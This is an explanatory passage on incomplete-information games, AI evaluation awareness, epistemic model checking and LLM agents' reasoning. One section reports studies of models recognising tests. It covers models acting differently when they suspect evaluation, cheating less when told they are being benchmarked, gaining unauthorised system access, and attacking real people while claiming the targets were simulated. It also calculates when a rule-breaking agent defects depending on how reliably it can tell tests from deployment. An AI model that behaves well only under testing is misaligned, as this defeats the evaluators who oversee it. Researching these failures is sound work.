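Foxabbott and colleagues represent each test as a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), a graph with three kinds of variable: chance variables (the AI's capability), decisions (the report and the deployment) and utilities (the two scores). An arrow into a chance variable or a utility means that the value of that variable depends on the variable at the other end. An arrow into a decision, called an information link, means that the agent sees the variable at the other end before deciding. The honesty test's diagram has an information link from the AI's capability to the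 human's decision, and the capability test's diagram does not.

A MAID also has a probability table for every variable except the decisions. The agents' strategies supply the missing tables, which turns the diagram into a Bayesian network, a standard probability model that can be used to calculate the expected scores. A decision's table has one row for each combination of values the agent might see, so each row corresponds to an equivalence class and every strategy is uniform. The human's table has four rows in the honesty test and two in the capability test.

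Any MAID can be converted into a game tree, which is usually larger. In both, the game is normally assumed to be common knowledge. An incomplete-information MAID, or II-MAID, drops this assumption. It consists of a set of agents and a set of models, one of which is designated as the true one. Each model contains a MAID and, for each agent, a probability distribution over all the models in the set. Because every model includes the agents' beliefs, a few models can represent beliefs about beliefs to any depth, and the evaluation game needs only two models.

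| Model | Game | The human is certain of | The AI is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S_H (true)** | honesty test | S_H | S_A |
| **S_A** | capability test | S_A | S_A |

In S_H, the human is certain of S_H and the AI is certain of S_A, so the human is aware of the AI's mistake. In S_A, both agents are certain of S_A, so the AI believes the human agrees that this is a capability test.

The beliefs have to meet one condition, which Foxabbott and colleagues take from Harsanyi and call coherence. For every agent i and model S,

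P_i^S({S′ : P_i^S′ = P_i^S}) = 1

Here P_i^S is agent i's distribution over models when S is the true model. The condition says that each agent is certain of its own beliefs, meaning that it gives probability 1 to the set of models in which it has the beliefs it actually has.

### A type that gives the truth probability 0

The models in which an agent has the same beliefs form an equivalence class, which serves as the agent's type. The human has two types, {S_H} and {S_A}. The AI has the same beliefs in both models, so it has only one type, {S_H, S_A}. Coherence requires the AI to assign all its probability to models in this class, but it can assign zero to some of them. The AI assigns all its probability to S_A, so it gives the true model, S_H, probability zero even though S_H is in its class.

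The AI is therefore certain that it is in a capability test but doesn't know it, like the warehouse robot whose prior assigned probability 0 to one lamp reading. But here the neglected possibility is the actual one. If we defined knowledge using only the models that the AI considers possible, the AI would "know" something false.

The AI's certainty also rules out a common prior. The AI gives S_H probability 0 whichever model is true, so any prior that produced its beliefs must also give S_H probability 0. The human could then never become certain of S_H by updating that prior.

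This obstacle would disappear if the AI gave S_H even a small probability q in both models. The prior that gives S_H probability q and S_A probability 1 − q would then produce everyone's beliefs, with the human learning which model is true and the AI learning nothing.

But this much doubt would not change what the AI does. If its capability is high, telling the truth gets it deployed in the honesty test but not in the capability test, and reporting low does the opposite, so it should tell the truth only if q is more than 1/2.

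### Why Nash equilibrium predicts so little here

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that an II-MAID has a Nash equilibrium if it has finitely many models, its variables have finitely many values and its agents have perfect recall. In such an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best according to that agent's own beliefs, given the others' strategies. As in ordinary games, the agents may have to randomise. The proof converts the II-MAID into a set of game trees and applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

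The difficulty is that a strategy has to cover every model, including those the agent considers impossible. The human is certain that this is the honesty test, so their expected score does not depend on what their strategy prescribes in the capability test. That part of the strategy can be anything, such as tossing a coin, but it is the only part that matters to the AI, which is certain that this is the capability test.

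If the human tosses a coin in the capability test regardless of the report, the AI expects the same score from every report. Always reporting low is then a best response, and the strategies are in equilibrium. But the same is true of any other reporting strategy, including complete honesty, so Nash equilibrium does not predict what the AI will report.

The equilibrium also conflicts with common knowledge of rationality. The AI believes that the human also takes this to be a capability test. If the AI always reports low in that test, a rational human would deploy it and score 0.4 on average, instead of tossing a coin. The AI is therefore responding to a human it should regard as irrational.

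One remedy is to require a best response from every type, including the human that the AI imagines. This gives a Bayesian equilibrium, which Foxabbott and colleagues prove exists in the corresponding game trees. They don't extend the result to II-MAIDs because they regard it as belonging to the stage before agents learn their types, which II-MAIDs don't represent. The requirement would still allow more than one prediction. For example, the AI could always report high, and the human in the capability test could deploy it only after a report of high.

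### Recursive best response

Foxabbott and colleagues' own solution assumes that agents think about each other's beliefs only to a finite depth. At the lowest level, an agent treats everyone else's strategy as fixed, so it faces an ordinary decision problem. The method solves that problem, starting with the agent's last decision if there are several. It then replaces the agent's beliefs with the resulting strategy, which shortens the hierarchy of beliefs by one level. For a hierarchy of depth k, repeating this k times gives every agent a strategy in the true game.

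In the evaluation game, they use a hierarchy of depth 3 and assume that the AI thinks the human expects truthful reports.

1. The human that the AI imagines cannot see the AI's capability and trusts its report, so this human deploys the AI only after a report of low.
2. The AI responds by always reporting low, and expects the human to deploy it.
3. The real human correctly predicts this. Since the real human can see the AI's capability, it deploys the AI only if the report is true.

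This produces the outcome calculated earlier, with expected scores of 0.8 and 0.9.

The prediction depends on the assumption at the lowest level. If the AI thought the human expected it to lie every time, the human it imagined would deploy it only after a report of high, so the AI would always report high. The real human would then deploy it only when its capability was high. The AI's expected score would fall to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the human's to 0.1. If the AI instead thought the human expected random reports, the imagined human would always deploy it, so the AI would have no reason to prefer one report to another.

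Foxabbott and colleagues say that their solution guarantees common knowledge of rationality. More precisely, agents choose best responses at every level above the lowest, where the method assumes a strategy. The method also requires agents to be "open-minded", which means that for each observation they might make, they give some probability to a model that allows it. Otherwise, an unexpected observation would leave an agent with no basis for choosing an action.

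Other researchers have proposed solutions for games without a common prior. In a mirage equilibrium, each agent assumes that its opponents' hierarchy of beliefs is one level shorter than its own. Belief-free equilibria do not depend on what agents believe about the state, but some games have none. Others have extended rationalizability to games without a common prior.

The human in the evaluation game does not need to choose between these theories. Deploying the AI only after a true report is best whatever the AI does, because the human can see whether the report is true. An evaluator who could not check the report would have to predict the AI's strategy, and that prediction would depend on the assumption at the lowest level.

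### When an agent can tell tests from deployment

The AI in this game knows that it is being evaluated but is wrong about the purpose. An agent may also be unsure whether it is being evaluated.

If a test and a real deployment lie in the same equivalence class, a uniform strategy prescribes the same action in both. This holds even if the agent strongly suspects a test, because it would have the same suspicion in deployment. If the agent can tell the two apart, it can follow one rule in tests and another in deployment, so good test results no longer show that it will behave well in deployment. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception that recognises evaluations may appear harmless in tests and behave differently once deployed.

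Many agents will fall between these extremes, with clues that are sometimes misleading. Suppose an agent gains 1 by breaking a rule in deployment but loses 4 if it breaks the rule in a test. If it thinks it is in a test with probability p, breaking the rule yields

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

on average, so it breaks the rule only if p is below 1/5. Suppose also that half of all situations are tests, and that the agent guesses correctly which kind it is in with probability a. When it guesses "deployment", the probability that it is really in a test is 1 − a. It therefore breaks the rule after this guess only if a is above 80%.

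| Accuracy of the agent's guesses | Chance of a test after guessing "deployment" | Breaks the rule in tests | Breaks the rule in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | never | never |
| **75%** | 25% | never | never |
| **85%** | 15% | 15% of the time | 85% of the time |
| **99%** | 1% | 1% of the time | 99% of the time |

Below the threshold, the tests correctly show how an agent behaves in deployment. Above it, an agent that guesses more accurately looks better in tests but behaves worse in deployment.

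An agent that cannot tell tests from real situations may still behave badly. If only one situation in a hundred were a test, an agent that could only guess at random whether it was being tested would break the rule everywhere, but the tests would reveal this.

### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give very different impressions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), applied two of these measures to models from 2025. The tests cast each model as a research assistant at an AI company and gave it opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers then counted how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test.

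| Model | Mentioned a test, without reasoning | Mentioned a test, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release)** | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Souly and colleagues report that models often raised the possibility that they were being tested, carried on with the task and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. A model that mentions this possibility therefore may not firmly believe it.

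Souly and colleagues tested whether models could tell tests from deployment by showing them pairs of transcripts, one from the institute's staff using a coding assistant and the other from a simulation of similar tasks. Most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right only 62% of the time. But they could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the stakes were unusually high.

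Souly and colleagues therefore separate suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Suspicion caused by the task doesn't necessarily spoil a test, because a model that meets the same task in deployment should be just as suspicious there. However, companies probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks that evaluators most want to test.

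Models can also get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The share of interactions in which the model disclosed this awareness fell from 11% to 2.3%.

The highest figure so far comes from December 2026. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

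The 96% rate of suspicion in tests has to be compared with the rate in real deployments to show how well the model can identify tests. If in 96% of deployments the model also considered the possibility that it was being tested, its suspicion would not help it distinguish the two. If it did so in only 5% of deployments, and tests and deployments were equally common, its suspicion would be right about 95% of the time.

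### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has tried to count only cases where a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. Its investigators examine the model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether this awareness is connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

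Changing what a model is told gives more direct evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that placed models in a coding environment that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the earlier Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%.

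Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's objective shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but their results may be compatible, because peralice's line also describes what the benchmark measures.

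All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect objective. This pattern resembles the evaluation game, in which the AI does badly because it is wrong about the purpose of the test. A gap between tests and deployment can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, not only safer.

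An agent can make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

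In a separate incident at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model's claim to be in a simulation may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do if it thought the situation were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

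## Auditing what agents can learn with a model checker

Whether an agent can tell a test from real use depends on its equivalence classes. If an auditor can write down a system's states and what each agent observes in each one, a program called a model checker can work out what every agent knows in every state. Testing formulas about knowledge in this way is called epistemic model checking.

### Three diners and 32 states

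A standard example is the dining cryptographers protocol, which David Chaum published in 1988. Three cryptographers hear that someone has anonymously paid for their dinner. The payer is either one of them or the US National Security Agency. They want to find out whether one of them paid, without learning who.

Each pair of diners tosses a coin that the third cannot see, so each diner sees two of the three coins. All three then announce whether their two coins landed on the same side or different sides, but a diner who paid says the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means a diner paid. Each coin affects two announcements, so the coins cancel out, and only the payer's reversal can make the number odd.

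There are four possibilities for who paid and eight for how the coins landed, which makes 32 starting states. Suppose diner A did not pay and sees two heads. Before anyone speaks, six states are still possible as far as A knows, because A doesn't know who paid or how the coin between B and C landed.

| Who paid | Hidden coin | B announces | C announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NSA** | heads | same | same |
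| **NSA** | tails | different | different |
| **B** | heads | different | same |
| **B** | tails | same | different |
| **C** | heads | same | different |
| **C** | tails | different | same |

If A hears "different" from B and "same" from C, two states remain. Either B paid and the hidden coin was heads, or C paid and it was tails. The opposite announcements also leave two states, one in which B paid and one in which C paid. If the NSA paid, only one state remains, so A knows that no diner paid. The same pattern holds for A's other coin results. After the announcements, the 32 states therefore form 16 classes of one state and 8 classes of two.

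### The privacy claim as a formula

For diner A, the claim is that this formula is true in all 32 states:

K_A(no diner paid) ∨ K_A(A paid) ∨ [K_A(B or C paid) ∧ ¬K_A(B paid) ∧ ¬K_A(C paid)]

The condition K_A(B or C paid) matters because, without it, a protocol in which nobody said anything would also pass.

Van der Meyden (2016), in *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence*, describes how the model checker MCK tests a formula like this:

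1. The auditor writes a script that lists the variables, which of them each agent observes, what is true at the start, and each agent's protocol.
2. MCK makes a copy of every variable for each tick of a clock and works out all possible runs.
3. It treats two runs as indistinguishable for A if everything A observes is the same at every tick. This gives A perfect recall.
4. It computes the set of runs in which the formula is false. If the set is empty, the protocol passes. Otherwise, every run in the set is a counterexample.

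MCK stores these sets as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs, so it does not have to list the runs individually. MCMAS, another widely used model checker, also uses these diagrams. It determines what an agent knows from the agent's current local state, so the auditor has to build anything the agent remembers into that state.

With 12 diners there are 53,248 starting states, and MCK took 2,775 seconds. Van der Meyden then added a step that removes variables irrelevant to the formula, which cut the time to 0.05 seconds. With 100 diners and about 10³² starting states, MCK took 9.69 seconds with this step. The step helps less with other protocols. Checking a longer protocol that lets several diners send messages took more than two hours for nine diners, even with the step.

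An auditor cannot establish privacy from the log of a single run, because checking privacy requires comparing runs that look the same to A. Computer scientists call properties that relate multiple runs hyperproperties. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) establishes the first formal connection between hyperproperties and partial observation in strategy logic.

### Secrets that leak without becoming known

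MCK's script treats a coin toss as a choice between two outcomes, without probabilities, so the formula would still be true if the hidden coin landed heads 99% of the time. But if A initially thought B and C equally likely to have paid, hearing "different" from B and "same" from C would then make A 99% sure that B had paid.

A secret can also leak when no probabilities are involved. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) considers a voter who answers yes or no to two proposals while someone tries to coerce the vote. If the coercer learns that the two answers match, only two of the four possibilities remain, yes-yes and no-no, but the coercer still knows neither answer. An obvious requirement, that the coercer never knows either answer, therefore doesn't rule out this leak.

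Tabatabaei and Jamroga address this by measuring uncertainty as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities left. The auditor can then require 2 bits of uncertainty, which rules out the leak in the example, where the coercer has only 1 bit. Formulas about knowledge can express the same requirements, but they may have to be exponentially longer.

### From what agents know to what they can bring about

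An auditor may also want to know whether an agent could learn a secret, or keep one, by acting in the right way. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses such abilities. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p means that the agents in group A have a strategy that eventually makes p true, whatever everyone else does. Replacing F with G means that they can keep p true forever. Tabatabaei and Jamroga combine ability with knowledge in the example of a social network user who wants to hide a post from outsiders:

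⟨⟨user⟩⟩G ¬K_outsider(what the post says)

Agents with only partial observations must use uniform strategies, but this still leaves two readings of what an agent "can" do. Suppose an attacker has to enter a four-digit PIN. Whatever the PIN is, some uniform strategy succeeds, such as "enter 4821" if the PIN is 4821. Under the objective reading, the strategy only has to work from the actual state, so the attacker can break in, and an auditor using this reading would find every PIN insecure. Under the subjective reading, the strategy must work from every state the attacker cannot rule out, so the attacker cannot break in.

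Epistemic strategy logic makes the difference explicit by using variables for strategies. In Belardinelli's *A Logic of Knowledge and Strategies with Imperfect Information*, "the attacker knows that some strategy works" (de dicto knowledge) and "there is a strategy that the attacker knows will work" (de re knowledge) are different formulas.

The logic can also express that a set of strategies is an equilibrium. If each agent either reaches its goal or does not, the formula requires, for every agent i,

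(∃y_i goal_i) → goal_i

Here y_i ranges over agent i's uniform strategies while the other agents keep theirs. The formula means that if agent i could reach its goal by changing only its own strategy, it already reaches that goal. Belardinelli extends this to several payoff levels by requiring that each agent get the highest payoff it could reach with the other agents' strategies fixed.

Belardinelli counts a formula as true of a system only if it is true in every initial state, so the equilibrium formula for the warehouse robots tests for an ex-post equilibrium. "Lift on a positive reading" fails this test because in w2 robot A lifts alone and would have done better to wait. "Never lift" passes, though it is the worse equilibrium. To confirm the better equilibrium, an auditor needs a tool that can average payoffs over an equivalence class.

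### Whose strategies the attacker knows

*A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) expresses equilibrium using only knowledge. It treats each agent's strategy as an extra "agent" whose only information is that strategy. In a two-player game, a player's strategy is a best response if someone who knew only the opponent's strategy would know that the player could not score more.

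This also lets an auditor specify whose strategies an attacker knows. In Huang and van der Meyden's example, a payment service overwrites a customer's card number with a random one once the merchant acknowledges payment, so an attacker who later copies the stored number cannot tell whether it is real. If the merchant never acknowledges payment, the service eventually tells the customer that the purchase is complete but leaves the real number in place. An attacker working with this merchant knows that the number is real. The same system can therefore pass if the attacker knows only its own strategy and fail if it also knows the merchant's.

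The method can also check knowledge-based programs. For programs that do not test common knowledge, it can determine whether an implementation exists and whether every implementation has a given property. The second check would help developers who write separate implementations of the same program.

### What checking costs

How hard it is to check an ATL formula depends on what the agents see and remember, and on how the auditor describes the system. As in Boolean observation games, a short description can define exponentially many states, so a method that is fast relative to the number of states may still be slow relative to the length of the description. The table combines results from *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) with earlier ones.

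| What agents see and remember | States listed individually | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| **The whole state** | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| **Part of the state, no memory** | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| **Part of the state, perfect recall** | undecidable | undecidable |

The last row gives Dima and Ţiplea's result about teams of two or more agents. It does not apply to the diners because they follow a fixed protocol that ends after three steps. The middle row gives He and colleagues' result for epistemic strategy logic without memory. They show that checking is PSPACE-complete if the states are listed and AEXP(poly)-complete, which is at least as hard as P^NEXP, if the states are described compactly. This corrects an earlier paper that had classified the compact version as NEXP-complete.

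*I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard algorithm for cases where the states are listed and the agents have no memory. The algorithm guesses a uniform strategy for the group, deletes every transition that the strategy never uses, and checks whether every remaining path satisfies the goal. A real computer cannot guess, so it may have to try every strategy. MCMAS tries them all, according to *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023). An agent with two actions and 30 equivalence classes has more than a billion uniform strategies.

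Jamroga and Kurpiewski start instead from a winning strategy that uses information the agent does not have. Their algorithm then repeatedly changes the strategy where it prescribes different actions in states the agent cannot tell apart. They tested it on random models and on drones that measure air pollution with faulty GPS. The table compares their algorithm with DominoDFS, an earlier search through uniform strategies, which was limited to 90 seconds.

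| Test | States | Repair produced a uniform strategy | Repair time | DominoDFS found one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random, small classes** | 1,000 | 100% | 62 s | timed out |
| **Random, large classes** | 1,000 | 10% | 61 s | timed out |
| **One drone** | 330 | 60% | 36 s | 90% |
| **One drone** | 10,648 | 60% | 42 s | timed out |
| **Two drones** | 31,122 | 40% | 61 s | not tested |

Each row averages ten models, all of which had a winning strategy for agents that see everything. A successful repair proves that the agent can reach its goal, but a uniform winning strategy may still exist if the repair fails. An auditor can therefore use the repair to find an attack but not to rule one out.

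An auditor can rule out an attack by modeling the attackers with more information than they really have. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a checker for agents that see the whole state and remember everything, and tests it on a cybersecurity scenario. If attackers with full information cannot disable a server, attackers with partial information cannot either. This method does not work for checking whether a secret stays hidden, because an attacker who sees the whole state already knows it.

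### Checking under common knowledge of rationality

An auditor often wants to know what a system will do if every agent pursues its own goal. Most research on this question checks whether a requirement holds in every Nash equilibrium. In *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games*, Nakanishi, Takata and Seki (2024) object that this assumes each agent knows the others' strategies. They check instead whether the requirement holds whenever the agents' rationality is common knowledge.

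The model assigns a strategy to each agent in each state, and an agent must have the same strategy in all states it cannot tell apart, which form an equivalence class. An agent is irrational in a state if another strategy would turn a loss into a win in at least one state of that class without turning any win into a loss. The auditor has to consider every set of strategies that can occur in some model where rationality is common knowledge.

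The two robots choosing a loading bay show how the results can differ. Suppose they win if they meet and lose otherwise, and each knows only its own choice. A robot going north would win by switching to south if the other is going south, but would lose by switching if the other is going north. The same is true of a robot going south, so both are rational in all four states, including the two where they miss each other. The requirement "the robots meet" therefore holds in every equilibrium without randomising, but common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee it.

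Nakanishi and colleagues give an example in which three players pass a token around. The player holding the token passes it to one of the other two, and a player wins if the token keeps coming back to them. A player's own choice does not affect whether they win, so every strategy is rational. Two players may therefore pass the token back and forth forever while the third loses.

Every Nash equilibrium is possible under common knowledge of rationality, since a model with a single state can represent it. A system that passes Nakanishi and colleagues' check therefore also passes the equilibrium check. But the stricter check may take more computation. If each player's move depends only on the current position, the equilibrium check is Π₂ᵖ-complete. The best known upper bound for the stricter check is coNEXP^NP, because the model of what the players know can be very large. Limiting the model to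 polynomial size lowers the upper bound to Π₂ᵖ.

### Model checking for AI agents

Developers have begun to use model checking on agents built from language models, mostly to check the order of events. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a state in such a model records the agent's task, memory and past tool calls. The language model can be a component that might produce any of several outputs. Typical conditions in these checks are that the user has logged in, that personal data has been exposed or that the agent has exceeded its budget. Such a check can detect an agent that sends out personal data, but not one whose harmless-looking messages let an observer infer the data.

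In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026), a language model proposes actions, and a separate "guard" allows an action only if a condition on what the agents know is true. An algorithm can check these conditions if they do not nest one agent's knowledge inside another's. The paper also proves that, as with the biased coin, changing the probabilities of possible events does not affect the guard's decisions as long as every probability stays above zero.

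*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports finding no earlier work that used model checking to test whether language-model agents follow their negotiation protocol. The paper checks individual messages while the agents run, which is faster than model checking but proves nothing about runs that have not happened.

### What the auditor has to supply

A model checker's result depends on what the auditor puts into the model. The diners' protocol shows what can go wrong:

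- **States:** the script allows at most one diner to have paid. If B and C had both paid, their reversals would cancel out, and A would wrongly conclude that the NSA paid. If the auditor adds these states, the formula fails.
- **Observations:** the formula covers what A learns alone. If A and C compare notes, they have seen all three coins and can work out whether B paid. To cover this case, the auditor has to test what the two know together.
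- **Goals:** the formula treats A's being 99% sure that B paid as acceptable. An auditor who disagrees has to add probabilities to the model and set a limit.

The auditor also has to model every channel through which information can travel. In MCK's script, all three diners speak at the same time step. A real payer might hesitate before saying the opposite of the truth, and A could then tell who paid. The script would still pass, because it has no variable for the hesitation. If the auditor adds one and lets A observe it, A can tell the two remaining states apart, and MCK finds a counterexample.

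Software agents can leak information in similar ways, for example through response times or shared files. MCK cannot detect a channel that is missing from the script, so the auditor has to look for such channels in the real system. If an agent runs on a trained neural network, it may be hard even to say what the agent observes.

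## Whether language-model agents fit the model

An agent built on a language model observes its context window, the text the model receives before producing its next output. Two states that put the same text in the window therefore belong to the same equivalence class. A language model's output is partly random, so the agent may still act differently in the two states. For such an agent, a uniform strategy has to mean the same probability of each action in both states, rather than the same action. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) applies a similar standard to games, treating a model as strategically robust if its action probabilities stay the same when the prompt changes but the payoffs do not.

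### The same information in different words

If an agent's information is what a prompt means, two prompts with the same meaning should lead to the same behaviour. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested ten models on 1,530 questions and about 11,150 altered versions of them. Some versions reworded the question through paraphrase or synonyms, while others changed only the presentation, such as the formatting or the order of the parts. For changes of similar severity, rewording led to inconsistent answers 19.69 percentage points more often than changing the presentation did. Paraphrases can shift the meaning slightly, so some of the inconsistency may be justified.

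*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) screened out such shifts when it paraphrased its questions about what a model would deal with first. Judges rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning or barely changed the wording, which left 262 of 285. Four models showed no statistically reliable change in their choices.

The effect of rewording also depends on the type of task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that rephrasing instructions only slightly reduced most frontier agents' accuracy on τ-bench, where only a narrow set of actions makes sense. On GAIA, where agents search the web freely, it reduced several agents' accuracy much more. A GAIA agent that interprets a question slightly differently may start a different search, and the error grows with each step. In a small pilot for *Read and Ignore* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's output stated that it needed an instruction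 in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. Its broader behavior, such as rereading files and never writing one, stayed the same under every rewording.

In *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model chose between options without communicating and scored only if they chose the same one. They succeeded 85% of the time. Randomly shuffling the options cut the success rate by 10.5 points on average, though by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Relying on the order is not clearly a mistake, because players who see the same list can sensibly use its order to coordinate by choosing the first item.

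Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt listed penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, all multiplied by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. Standard theory predicts that this has no effect on play, because it only changes the units. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales, from 200,000 decisions in total.

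| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% |

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. Han and colleagues could not explain this.

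The prediction of no effect assumes that the agent cares only about the penalties. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, and an agent that also valued loyalty to its partner could reasonably cooperate more as the penalties shrank. Loyalty would not explain Grok's choices, since it mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and cooperated when they were larger.

### Consequences the agent has not worked out

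If E is true in every state in an agent's equivalence class, and F is true wherever E is, then F is also true in every state in the class. The agent therefore knows everything that follows from what it knows, a property called logical omniscience. For example, an agent that knows the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win. Such an agent would gain nothing from thinking, because it would already know every conclusion it could reach.

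*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measures how far three open-weight models fall short of this. The models repeatedly played a game against an opponent and had to work out which of two types it was. In the easiest version, the prompt gave each type's strategy, so the model only had to compare the two strategies with the opponent's past moves. In the second version, each type had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds. In the third, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model first had to derive the strategies.

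The larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time in the first version and less than 65% of the time in the second. In the third, some did little better than chance. In separate tests, the models could estimate an opponent's strategy and a game's equilibrium, but they failed when they had to combine the steps. The three versions also differ in other ways, and all three models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

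Another test is to tell an agent something it could have worked out. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave models in a simulated AI development race a card listing the immediate consequences of each combination of moves. A logically omniscient agent would play the same with or without the card. The card changed only 3.3% of first-round decisions, but play diverged more in later rounds.

### Knowing what one does not know

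Equivalence classes also give agents perfect introspection. An agent has the same class in every state it cannot rule out, so it knows the same things in all of them. It therefore knows what it knows (positive introspection) and knows what it does not know (negative introspection):

K_A(E) is contained in K_A(K_A(E)), and not-K_A(E) is contained in K_A(not-K_A(E))

Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from a language model's internal activity. For four of five hidden facts, the probe was more accurate than the language model's own answer. The exception was a secret word, for which they had to build the probe differently.

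A probe might do the reasoning itself instead of reading off the model's. As a check, the same kind of probe, trained directly on the information in the prompt, did little better than chance at finding a game's equilibrium, so the language model must have done much of the reasoning.

This is a failure of introspection if the model's belief is what the probe finds, because the model then has a belief that it cannot report accurately. If the belief is instead the model's stated answer, the model just got the answer wrong. The models that mentioned they might be in a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real are perhaps a clearer case of failed introspection, since they seem to have lost track of their own uncertainty.

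### What Amy thinks Ben thinks

Tests of nested knowledge include questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" Suppose Amy and Ben watch someone put a cake in a cupboard, Ben leaves, and Amy sees the cake moved to the fridge. To answer correctly, a model has to distinguish the move to the fridge, which determines where Amy thinks the cake is, from the earlier placement in the cupboard, which determines where she thinks Ben thinks it is. If Ben had stayed, the last move would have determined both, and the model could have answered correctly without using any information about Ben.

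*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's effective order as the number of distinct events behind it. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, were found to have an effective order of four, so high scores on such benchmarks are weak evidence of deep reasoning. The researchers then wrote 1,000 questions whose effective order matches the order in their wording. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models answered directly.

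| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 92 | 62 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 69.5 | 33 | 42.5 | 16 | 21.5 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 60 | 49 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14 |
| **Average** | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20 | 21.9 |

A first-order question is about another agent's beliefs, and robot 0 doesn't have to reason any deeper than that in the cup game. The largest drops come at the second and fourth orders. Language models can skip some of this reasoning in Hanabi because published conventions specify what each hint implies.

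People also found the questions hard. In a small pilot in which they could not reread the stories, they answered a third of them correctly overall, and about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions.

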